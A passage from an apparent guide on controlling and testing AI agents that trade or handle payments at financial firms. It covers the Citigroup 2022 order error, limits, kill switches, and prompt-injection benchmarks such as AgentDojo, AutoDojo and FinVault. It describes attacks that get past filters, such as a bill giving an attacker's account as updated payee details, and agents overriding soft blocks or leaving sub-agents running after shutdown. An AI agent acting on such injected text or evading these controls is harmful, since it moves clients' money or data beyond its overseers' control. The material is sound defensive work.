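Whereas Knight's software did something nobody had asked for, the software at Citigroup Global Markets in London carried out a trader's mistaken entry. On 2 May 2022, a bank holiday, the trader meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million but entered 58 million in the field for the number of units. According to the FCA, this created 349 orders worth $444 billion.

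The trader checked the basket's value on the screen. The system should have multiplied the number of units by the index price, but its price feed was unavailable, so it multiplied by −1 instead. The screen therefore displayed −58,000,000, which looked right for a $58 million sale.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Most were *soft blocks*, which a trader can override, and one click overrode them all. *Hard blocks*, which a trader cannot override, stopped $248 billion of the orders. A soft limit on the value of the whole basket also triggered, but it could not show the value because of the missing market data. A final pop-up gave the remaining total as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

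The next system rejected another $7 billion. It then began selling the remaining $189 billion in small amounts over the day and suspended orders worth $163 billion. The trader noticed an unexpected position and cancelled the basket 14 minutes after entering it. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares. A broad index of European shares excluding the UK briefly fell to just over 4% below its previous close, and the bank lost $48 million.

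Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013, and the limit was $4 billion by the time of the incident, but the London desk had no such block. The FCA found that one would have cancelled every order before any reached the market. It fined the firm £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the safety of large UK banks and investment firms, fined it a further £33.9 million (PRA, *Final Notice*, 2024).

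A limit also has to be low enough to stop mistaken orders. Citigroup's hard block in London was $2 billion per order, while orders in the intended basket averaged about $166,000. A trading desk needs some room for unusually large trades, but an agent with one narrow task can have a much tighter limit. Limits also go out of date. Early in the Covid pandemic, Citigroup raised the threshold for suspending an order from a 5% price movement to 15%, and did not review it again until after the incident.

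An agent could get past a soft block as easily as the trader did, by sending whatever reply the software accepts. Its account should therefore not have permission to override warnings, and each warning should either stop the order or send it to a person. If the software can't calculate an order's value to check it against a limit, it should reject the order.

Monitoring did little to help. The team that normally watched these orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not escalate the 284 alerts about large orders. The desk was trying to find out why the market had fallen and did not at first connect the fall with Citigroup's own sale. A second team's system filtered out most of the alerts, and the team's email about the problem arrived 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the basket.

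### How much an agent can trade before a limit stops it

Suppose an agent may send up to 20 orders a minute, each worth up to $250,000. Each order may look harmless on its own, but at those limits they total $5 million a minute, or $50 million in ten minutes. If the gateway also enforces a total limit of $5 million, it stops the agent after 20 orders, or one minute.

The total limit works this well only if it counts orders when the agent sends them. If it counted completed trades instead, and each trade took three minutes to confirm, the gateway would not count $5 million until the fourth minute. By then the agent would have sent 80 orders worth $20 million. Knight's position limits had this weakness because they left out open orders.

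The firm also has to decide whether sales offset purchases when it applies a limit. If the agent keeps buying $250,000 of a share and selling it again, its net position never exceeds $250,000, so a $5 million limit on net positions would still let it trade $300 million in an hour. If each trade cost 0.05% in fees and price differences, the firm would lose $150,000 an hour. A second limit on purchases and sales added together would stop this.

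The limit should cover every agent that trades for the same account. Ten agents with separate $5 million limits can trade $50 million in the first minute, perhaps all in the same direction if they use the same model and read the same news. The firm could instead give them a shared $5 million limit, but one faulty agent might then use it all and block the others.

None of these limits blocks an order just because it is a bad idea. An agent that misreads a company's results and buys $4 million of its shares stays within all of them. The firm should therefore set the total at an amount it could afford to have the agent invest wrongly.

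### Why stopping an agent is harder than stopping a program

A kill switch that only ends the agent's process stops new orders, but orders the agent has already sent remain at the broker or the exchange. If the agent sends 20 orders a minute and each takes three minutes to complete, about 60 orders worth up to $15 million could still be open when the process ends.

The European standard requires firms to be able to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately, on every market they use. They must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible for each order. An order from an agent should therefore carry the agent's name and task number, so that staff can cancel one faulty agent's orders without cancelling everyone else's.

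Exchanges provide a backup, because the European rules reproduced by Better Regulation require them to be able to cancel a member's open orders at the member's request. A firm that trades through a broker should know whom to phone at the broker. Cancelling can take longer than expected even when no agent is involved. At Citigroup, the trader looked into the unexpected position at 09:07 and, after several attempts, cancelled the basket at 09:10.

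Some trades are safe only in pairs. Suppose an agent buys $5 million of shares and plans to sell index futures, contracts whose value follows the market, to protect the firm against a general fall in share prices. If somebody stops the agent between the two trades, the firm owns the shares without that protection, and a 4% fall would cost it about $200,000.

The PRA describes a loss of this kind at Citigroup in May 2018. To transfer a client's holding from another bank, the firm had to buy and sell the same 3,516,027 shares at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders for exceeding its size limit. Staff noticed only the rejected purchase, split it in two and sent an order for 2 million shares in time for the closing auction. They found the rejected sale only after the auction. The purchase pushed up the closing price, the price fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7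 million. The monitoring system had not shown that the two orders were linked.

Cancelling every open order can also be a mistake, because some may limit a loss. The European standard requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market, and to have another way to manage the orders and positions it leaves behind. At a firm with a trading desk, a trader could take over the unfinished hedge. The agent should not finish the hedge itself, because whatever caused the firm to stop it may also affect its next order.

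An agent may also have started *sub-agents*, which carry out parts of its task, or scheduled a job for later. If it has scheduled a sale of the remaining shares for four o'clock, stopping the agent at three doesn't cancel the sale. Many firms also run software that restarts any program that fails, which could restart the agent.

Staff can block orders at the risk gateway without first finding all these processes. Every sub-agent and scheduled job should use credentials tied to the original task, so that the gateway can refuse all orders from that task at once. Staff can then cancel the open orders, end the processes and delete the scheduled jobs. Finally, they should compare the firm's records with the broker's, because some orders may have been filled before they could be cancelled.

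The firm should decide in advance who may use the kill switch and when. Knight had no such procedure, so its technology staff looked for the fault while the router kept trading. The SEC concluded that the staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Stopping an agent that is working properly for ten minutes will usually cost much less than leaving a faulty one connected.

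### Proving that an order obeys the rules

*Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) proposes replacing ordinary limit checks with mathematical proofs. The design uses Lean 4, a programming language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the stated rules. A compliance officer writes a rule in English, such as a ban on trades above 10% of the firm's available daily capital. Aristotle, an AI model from the company Harmonic, then translates the rule into Lean.

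When an agent proposes an order, software outside the agent turns it into a claim for Lean to check. Suppose the firm has $40 million available, its rules limit the order to $4 million, and the agent wants to buy 50,000 shares at $100 each. The claim would be that $5 million is no more than $4 million. No proof of that exists, so the software blocks the order and records which rule it broke. The software also blocks any order it can't find a proof for, which is the safer default.

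Rashie maps this design to Rule 15c3-5 and to FINRA Rule 3110, which requires brokers to supervise their business, and claims it would make a firm "absolutely impervious to regulatory violations". The paper reports no test of the system that could support this claim. Its speed figure of five microseconds per check comes from Amazon Web Services' tests of Cedar, a language for access permissions, not from tests of trading rules. Guda and colleagues also point out that the paper has no adversarial threat model.

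Rashie considers the translation step the main weakness and discusses attacks on it. Lean can confirm that an order satisfies the translated rule, but not that the translation matches what the compliance officer meant. If the translation of "available daily capital" leaves out open orders, the firm may exceed its limit even if every proof is valid. An attacker might also get the translator to treat a forbidden action as permitted. Rashie suggests a fixed table linking financial terms to Lean symbols, and a trial period in which the firm compares Lean's decisions with those of human reviewers before letting Lean block anything.

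A proof also depends on its inputs. Citigroup's system valued the trader's basket at −$58 million, which is below any positive limit, so a proof using that figure would have shown the order to be within the limit. Checking the agent's order would not have prevented Knight's loss either, because the router created the excess orders later in the path. And if the software checks two orders at once, each may fit within the remaining capital even though together they exceed it, unless the software sets capital aside for each order as it approves it.

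Much of the law cannot be reduced to a claim about one order. Rule 15c3-5 requires the limits to be appropriate, the broker to review them and its chief executive to certify them. A proof that an order is below $2 billion does not show that $2 billion is a sensible limit. Rule 3110 similarly depends on people who supervise the business and respond to problems. Rule 15c3-5 also requires controls to be reasonably designed, not certain to work. Rashie argues that a filter that might occasionally miss a bad order fails the test of "exclusive control", but that phrase concerns who controls the checks.

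Proofs are most likely to be worth the effort where many rules interact. For example, Amazon Web Services used Lean to prove that a Cedar rule forbidding an action always overrides one permitting it. Testing individual cases could not fully establish this. Checking the $5 million limit takes only an addition and a comparison, which ordinary code can do just as predictably.

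## How are the controls tested in production-like conditions?

A firm tests these controls by attempting the actions they should stop, first in a copy of production and later on live systems under tight restrictions. These attempts are necessary because a limit can exist without being enforced. Knight Capital had a $2 million position limit, but no software linked it to the firm's orders. One deliberate breach in a test would have exposed the gap.

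### What makes a test environment production-like

A *production-like* environment has its own copies of production's identity system, network rules, policy gate and limits, built from the same release files. It holds synthetic clients and sends its orders to a simulated market. Its credentials and addresses have to differ from production's, because a key that worked in both environments would repeat the fault behind the PocketOS deletion. A program can compare the two environments every night and report any other difference.

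The simulated market should also produce faults. For the wealth manager, it should reject one order, fill half of another, confirm a third several minutes late, and stop sending prices for a while. The gap in prices matters because a simulator that always supplied them would not have reproduced the misleading value on the Citigroup trader's screen.

In 2026, AI developers' tests reached real organisations because their isolation was misconfigured, so a test environment needs its own egress limits. The wealth manager should check those limits before giving the agent any hostile documents.

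Even a careful copy of production leaves things out.

| What the simulation misses | Example | Where the firm can look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that staff made by hand in production | One server still has an old rule | Comparison of live settings with the release files |
| Clients nobody thought to invent | A client gives instructions for her mother's account as well as her own | Replay of past cases |
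| Suppliers' real behaviour | The model provider responds slowly on a busy morning | Shadow running on live emails |
| The market's reaction to the firm's own orders | A large sale lowers the price that the agent reads next | Small live orders |
| Pressure on staff | Reviewers check carefully because they know it is a test | Unannounced drills |

Some faults will get past all of these tests. Guda and colleagues found the most consequential faults in their know-your-customer system through internal audit, not adversarial testing.

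### Testing the model and testing the control

Testers can hide an instruction in a client's document that tells the model to send data outside the firm. If no data leaves, the model may have ignored the instruction, or it may have followed it and the egress proxy blocked the request. The test is evidence that the proxy works only if the proxy blocked a request.

Testers can check the control without the model by running a short script in the agent's sandbox, under the agent's test service account. The script makes the forbidden tool calls directly, as a model would if it obeyed every attacker. Fixed rules should produce the same result each time, so the testers get a clear answer within minutes.

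Testers give the model hostile documents many times and count how often it attempts something forbidden, including attempts that the controls block. Counting only completed attacks would credit the model with resisting attacks that the proxy blocked.

The two tests need different pass marks. A control should block every forbidden request, and any that gets through is a fault to fix. A model will probably attempt a few, so the firm has to estimate how often the controls will have to act. If the model follows the instructions in 2% of hostile emails and the firm receives 50 of them a month, the controls alone will have to prevent harm about once a month. A broken control would still need fixing if the rate were lower, because the next model version might follow such instructions more often.

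### A test plan for the wealth manager

The time limits and record counts in this plan are invented, and a firm would set its own.

| Test | What the testers do | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked destinations | Try forbidden addresses from inside the agent's own sandbox | Every attempt fails and appears in the log within a minute; the fund-price request still works |
| Canary records | Plant 20 fake clients among 2,000 synthetic ones, then process 1,000 emails about other clients | The agent never opens a canary record, and no canary detail appears outside the database; a deliberate leak sets off the alert |
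| Forbidden pairs of duties | Use the agent's account to attempt each pair on the same payment | The payment system refuses the second action unless the duty matrix allows it |
| Injected instructions | Hide instructions in emails, attachments and fund documents | No forbidden action succeeds; the model's attempts stay below a rate set beforehand; the agent still completes at least 95% of the work it completes without attacks |
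| Policy gate failure | Stop the gate, slow it down, corrupt its replies and fill its log storage | No tool call gets through; after a restart, each approved action happens at most once |
| Kill-switch drill | Start a fault without warning the staff on duty | Staff stop the agent within five minutes; no later order reaches the broker; normal service resumes within two hours with matching records |

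The destination test has to run inside the sandbox, because a network engineer's laptop may send traffic by a different route. The testers should try an unlisted website, a numeric address, a name lookup, the cloud metadata service and a second account at an approved provider. Where possible, they should send requests to a server they control and confirm from another machine that it is working. Otherwise a request might fail because the server was down, and the testers would wrongly record that the proxy had blocked it.

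The canary test has the same weakness. An alert that never goes off may be broken, so the plan includes a deliberate leak. The testers should also leak one record in encoded form to see whether the search catches it. If the agent opens a canary record while answering somebody else's email, the limit on reading has failed even though nothing left the firm.

The payment matrix covers six duties, which form 15 pairs. It forbids 12 pairs and allows three under conditions. Testers should try each pair in both orders, running each order once within a single session and once across two, which makes 60 attempts. For the three conditional pairs, they should also check that the action succeeds when the condition holds, because a system that refused everything would pass the other tests. Testers should also have an adviser try to approve a payment that her own agent prepared.

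Programmers often write software to continue when a check does not respond, so that the service stays available. If a policy gate works this way, an attacker can bypass it by overloading it. Slowing the gate down is a better test than shutting it off, because the tools may handle a clear failure correctly but treat a long delay as approval.

Testers could set up 12 simulated orders for the kill-switch drill: three awaiting approval, three approved but not yet sent, three open at the broker, one half filled and two scheduled for the afternoon. The staff on duty would then have to find and deal with all 12. They would also have to answer clients' emails by hand until the agent is back, because an outage can also harm clients, for example by leaving someone without the money she needs to buy a house.

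A shutdown test should measure time from when the fault begins rather than when somebody presses the switch. A trading agent that sends 20 orders a minute would send only one or two during a five-second shutdown, but it would already have sent 100 if nobody noticed the fault for five minutes.

People who did not build the agent should run the plan and repeat it whenever the firm changes the model, tools or permissions. The script for blocked destinations uses few enough resources to run every night.

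### What AgentDojo shows about banking agents

Public benchmarks mostly measure how models and the defences around them respond to hostile text. In *AgentDojo* (2024), Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues built simulated applications whose records an agent can change. The banking application has 11 tools, 16 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill from a file, and nine attacker goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker. Pairing every task with every goal gives 144 banking cases. Fixed code then checks the simulated accounts to see whether the money moved. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge because the hostile text might fool it too.

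The 2024 results are now dated. Models at the time solved fewer than 66% of the full set of tasks, even without an attack. A planted message that correctly named the user and the model succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-4o 47.7% of the time. Successful attacks fell to 7.5% when the agent had to choose its tools before reading any outside text and could use no others. But in 17% of cases, the tools needed for the legitimate task were also enough for the attack, as when an agent that needs a payment tool to pay a bill can use it to send money to an attacker.

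*AutoDojo*, a 2026 benchmark built on AgentDojo, shows how much testing with a fixed set of attacks can overstate a defence's effectiveness. A second language model rewrites each attack up to six times, given only how often previous versions worked and no information about which defence the agent has. These results are for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini across the banking, travel and Slack tasks.

| Defence | How it works | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
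|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Removes sentences that look like injected instructions | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | Removes sentences that look like injected instructions | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | A language model rewrites the text without injected instructions | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | Checks the agent's actions against a plan based on the user's request | 2.6% | 6.4% |

A bank that tested PIGuard only with the fixed attacks would have concluded that it stopped everything. In one banking case, the adaptive attack was a bill with no sentence that read as an instruction. It presented the attacker's account as the payee's updated details, so the filter found nothing to remove and the agent paid. A rule requiring the payee's account to come from the firm's own records would have blocked that payment however the bill was worded.

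Newer models resist attacks better but are still not safe. DeepSeek-v4-Pro resisted more than 90% of the fixed attacks without any defence. With PIGuard added, it resisted all of them, but 13.2% of the adaptive banking attacks succeeded. PIGuard also reduced the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed from 89.5% to 54.4%, because it removed text that the agent needed.

*AutoDojo* also found that agents are easier to mislead when the user has them take details or instructions from a document. It tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on the banking tasks without a defence. When the user specified the action and all its details, 13.9% of attacks succeeded. When the agent had to read the amount or payee from a file, 23.2% did, and when the user told it to follow whatever instructions a document contained, 66.7% did. The last figure is imprecise because it comes from a single task and nine attacks,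 but the three types of request ranked similarly in most of the other groups of tasks. The wealth manager's test emails should therefore include vague requests such as "please deal with the attached", since clients write that way.

### What FinVault adds

AgentDojo's banking tasks concern one customer's account. *FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulates work inside financial firms, including loan approvals, insurance claims, cross-border payments and money-laundering checks. Its 31 scenarios are built around real regulatory violations and include permission checks, audit logs and databases the agent can alter. The scenarios contain 107 weaknesses, each tested with eight attacks and one legitimate request, for 963 cases in all. The attacks arrive in the request itself, for example when somebody pretends to be a senior manager, whereas AgentDojo's arrive in planted documents.

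The average attack success rate ranged from 50.0% against Alibaba's Qwen3-Max to 6.7% against Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Role-playing and invented scenarios generally worked better than technical tricks such as encoding the request. Insurance was often the weakest area, perhaps because claims involve more exceptions and discretion than credit decisions.

Yang and colleagues also tested three *guard models*, which screen text for signs of an attack. Meta's LLaMA Guard 4 caught the most attacks, 61.1%, but also flagged 29.9% of legitimate requests. At that rate, it would stop almost 600 legitimate payments a day at a firm that prepares 2,000. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged only 12.2% of legitimate requests but caught just 22.1% of attacks.

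A guard can do better by following the whole task. *FinHarness* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scores the risk of each proposed tool call and adds up the last five scores. In one attack, every step looked harmless, with a score of 0.22. The fifth step brought the total to 1.10, above the threshold of 1, so the system sent the case to a stronger model to check. The agent then passed the case to a person.

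This design reduced the success rate of 107 FinVault attacks from 38.3% to 15.0%, while approvals of legitimate requests fell only slightly, from 41.1% to 39.3%. Two other guards cut the attack success rate below 3%, but the agent then approved just 8.4% of legitimate requests. On a separate set of 856 attacks, FinHarness stopped only four percentage points more than the comparison system. The agent was GPT-4o-mini, an older model that approved fewer than half of the legitimate requests even without a guard, so a firm would have to repeat the test with its own agent.

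Yang and colleagues acknowledge that FinVault's simulated systems are smaller and simpler than a bank's. FinVault's success rate also counts a minor breach the same as a ruinous one. Neither benchmark tests whether the wealth manager's own order system rejects a release command. They are more useful for comparing models and for finding kinds of attack to include in the firm's own plan.

### What 300 clean tests prove

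Suppose the agent handles 300 test cases without a failure. If its true chance of failing any one case is *p*, the chance of a clean run of *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The bound is therefore about 1%, or roughly three divided by the number of clean tests. For an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day, a 1% failure rate means about 100 failures a day. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 tests are too few to show it. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take about 30,000 clean tests. A single failure among the original 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

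The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. If testers ran 30 documents ten times each and the agent responded almost identically to each document every time, they would have the equivalent of little more than 30 independent tests, and the bound would be nearly 10%. The tests also have to resemble the agent's real work, since testing it on 300 clear requests to sell a fund gives little evidence of how it would handle a confused email from a grieving client.

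Even a correctly calculated bound on the failure rate offers less assurance against an attacker, because he chooses what the agent reads. A failure rate of 1% could mean that every hostile document works once in 100 attempts, or that one document in 100 works every time. In the second case, an attacker who finds the document that works will send only that one, and his success rate will be close to 100%.

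In FinVault's tests, 6.7% of attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded. But an attacker needs only one technique to work, and 26.2% of the weaknesses were exploited by at least one of the eight techniques.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) found a similar gap with automated attacks on 80 AgentDojo cases. One model wrote an injection, another scored the agent's response, and the first used the score to improve the injection. Against OpenAI's GPT-5, the overall success rate was about 5%, but it was 30% when only one of four independent attempts had to succeed. Four attempts at 5% each could give at most 20%, so the two figures must count attempts differently. They still show that an average can badly understate the threat from a persistent attacker.

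The firm can make it harder for an attacker to find a document that works. Hofer and colleagues found that attacks developed on small open models did not work on GPT-5, which suggests that an attacker needs access to the target. At the wealth manager, an attacker would learn little from the drafts because an adviser reads them before sending, and an alert on repeated blocked requests might expose him before he succeeded. But *AutoDojo*'s attacks needed only a count of successes, which an attacker can get by checking how many payments reach his account.

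Fixed controls need a different kind of evidence. Once the order system has refused the agent's release command, testers learn more from trying 299 other forbidden requests than from repeating the same one 299 times, because a rule usually fails on a case its writer overlooked.

### From past cases to live use

After the agent passes in the simulation, the firm can bring it closer to real work in three stages.

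In a *replay*, the agent processes past emails, and staff compare its proposals with what advisers did at the time. Because the emails are real, the replay should run inside production's boundaries, and the agent should not be able to write to any live system. The agent should also see only what the firm knew on the day, because if the client's record already shows that she sold 400 units, it can copy the answer. A replay cannot test a conversation, because if the agent asks the client what she meant, no past email contains her reply.

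In *shadow running*, the agent processes the day's live emails while the adviser answers them as usual, without seeing the agent's work. Software records the orders and drafts the agent would have created but passes none of them on. Client data still goes to the model provider, so the egress controls must work fully from the first day. When the agent and the adviser disagree, a colleague should judge the two answers without knowing who wrote which, because the adviser will sometimes be wrong.

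At 150 emails a day, four working weeks of shadow running produce 3,000 cases. If none contains a serious error, the 95% upper bound on the serious error rate is about 0.1%, or roughly one error every seven working days. The firm can then decide whether its advisers would catch errors at that rate. Shadow running does not test how the agent behaves after an order system rejects its proposal, because no proposal reaches the order system.

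A *capped pilot* lets the agent's actions take effect on a small scale. The wealth manager could start with one adviser's 80 clients and allow ten proposals a day of up to £5,000 each. The agent could then wrongly sell at most £50,000 a day, even if the adviser approved every proposal without reading it. The client who needs £40,000 for her house would still get her money through an adviser, as before.

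Before the pilot starts, the firm should write down what will end it. One canary alert might be enough, or two wrong proposals in a week. People who have spent months on a project are likely to find reasons why each failure doesn't count, and a written rule makes that harder. The firm should raise the caps only after a period of clean results at the current level.

### What the European trading standard requires

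Firms that use algorithmic trading in the EU must already follow a similar sequence. The European Commission's 2017 standard requires them to establish clear methods for developing and testing a trading algorithm before deploying or substantially updating it, and a designated person must authorise the release. A new model version that can change which orders an agent sends looks like a substantial update.

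*Conformance testing* checks whether the firm's system communicates properly with the exchange, or with the broker that provides access to it, and whether it processes market data correctly. It would show, for example, whether an agent's software can mistake a half-filled order for a complete one, but not whether the agent should have placed the order.

Article 7 requires the firm to test for unintended behaviour, and for behaviour in stressed markets, in an environment separate from production. The firm may use an environment supplied by an exchange, broker or vendor but remains responsible for the tests. Article 8 then requires limits on an algorithm's first live use, covering the number of financial instruments, the price, value and number of orders, the size of positions, and the number of markets. The wealth manager's pilot caps similarly limit first live use, but in a slower business.

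Article 10 also requires a stress test as part of the firm's annual self-assessment. The firm must show that its systems can handle twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. For AI agents, those past peaks may be too low, because a firm can start 20 more copies in an afternoon. A safer test would use the most messages that all the permitted copies could send together. It should also include the people who approve orders, because they will probably reach their limit before the computers do.

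### The FCA's AI Live Testing

In the UK, the FCA works with some firms while they test AI, through a scheme called AI Live Testing. It opened applications in July 2025 and planned two cohorts of about five to ten firms each (FCA, 2025). The first cohort includes NatWest, Monzo and Santander, according to Digital Watch's *FCA launches AI Live Testing for UK financial firms*. These firms are exploring uses such as financial advice, debt resolution and complaints handling, with help from the FCA and its technical partner, Advai. The scheme also covers how firms should evaluate AI and monitor it in live use.

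The second cohort is more relevant to agents that take actions. Retail Banker International (2026) reports that the cohort's eight firms include Barclays, Lloyds and UBS, and that their projects include payments made by agents. The trials involve real customers in a controlled live setting, so they can reveal things that tests with synthetic clients cannot, such as whether customers understand what they have authorised.

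The second cohort began testing in April 2026, and the FCA (2026) expected it to finish by the end of the year. An evaluation report is due in the first quarter of 2027. Until then, the main published findings are in the FCA's guidance on good and poor practice, which includes no failure rates for agents or their controls. The evaluation may not include any either, since two small groups of firms with very different projects are better suited to case studies.

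### Imitating real attackers on live systems

Threat-led penetration testing under DORA goes further because the testers attack live production systems. Firms that authorities select must normally have such a test at least every three years, covering several or all of their critical or important functions. The test can find faults that exist only in production, such as old accounts left open or alerts that nobody reads.

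The test starts with research into who might attack the firm and how. Testers then use those attackers' methods for at least 12 weeks. The firm's defenders don't know about the test, because a warning would change how closely they watched. Afterwards, the testers and defenders review the test together, and the firm draws up a plan to fix what they found.

The rules include safeguards because real clients depend on these systems. A small control team inside the firm knows about the test, follows its progress and can suspend it. The firm must manage the risk of damage to data, assets and services. The testers need proven expertise and professional indemnity insurance. A firm that uses its own staff as testers needs its authority's approval and must bring in outside testers for at least every third test. The largest banks, which the European Central Bank supervises directly, must always use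 outside testers. If the test covers the systems of a supplier, such as an agent's model provider, the firm must secure the supplier's participation and remains responsible for the test.

Testing an agent requires extra care because it might follow a test instruction more thoroughly than the testers intended. Testers should aim injected text at canary clients, direct any stolen data to a server under the control team's authority, and use a payee account that belongs to the firm. An instruction that names a single canary record would test the same route as one to "send all client records", which would be reckless even in a test. The control team should also be able to use the agent's kill switch without first explaining the test to the staff who normally operate it.

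Most smaller firms will never have a test on this scale. The Financial Stability Board's June draft encourages firms of all kinds to include AI scenarios in their cyber tests and exercises, in proportion to their size and risks. The wealth manager could run a small test by emailing its live agent a hidden instruction to look up one canary client. It would learn whether the agent obeyed, which control, if any, stopped it, and how long it took anyone to notice.
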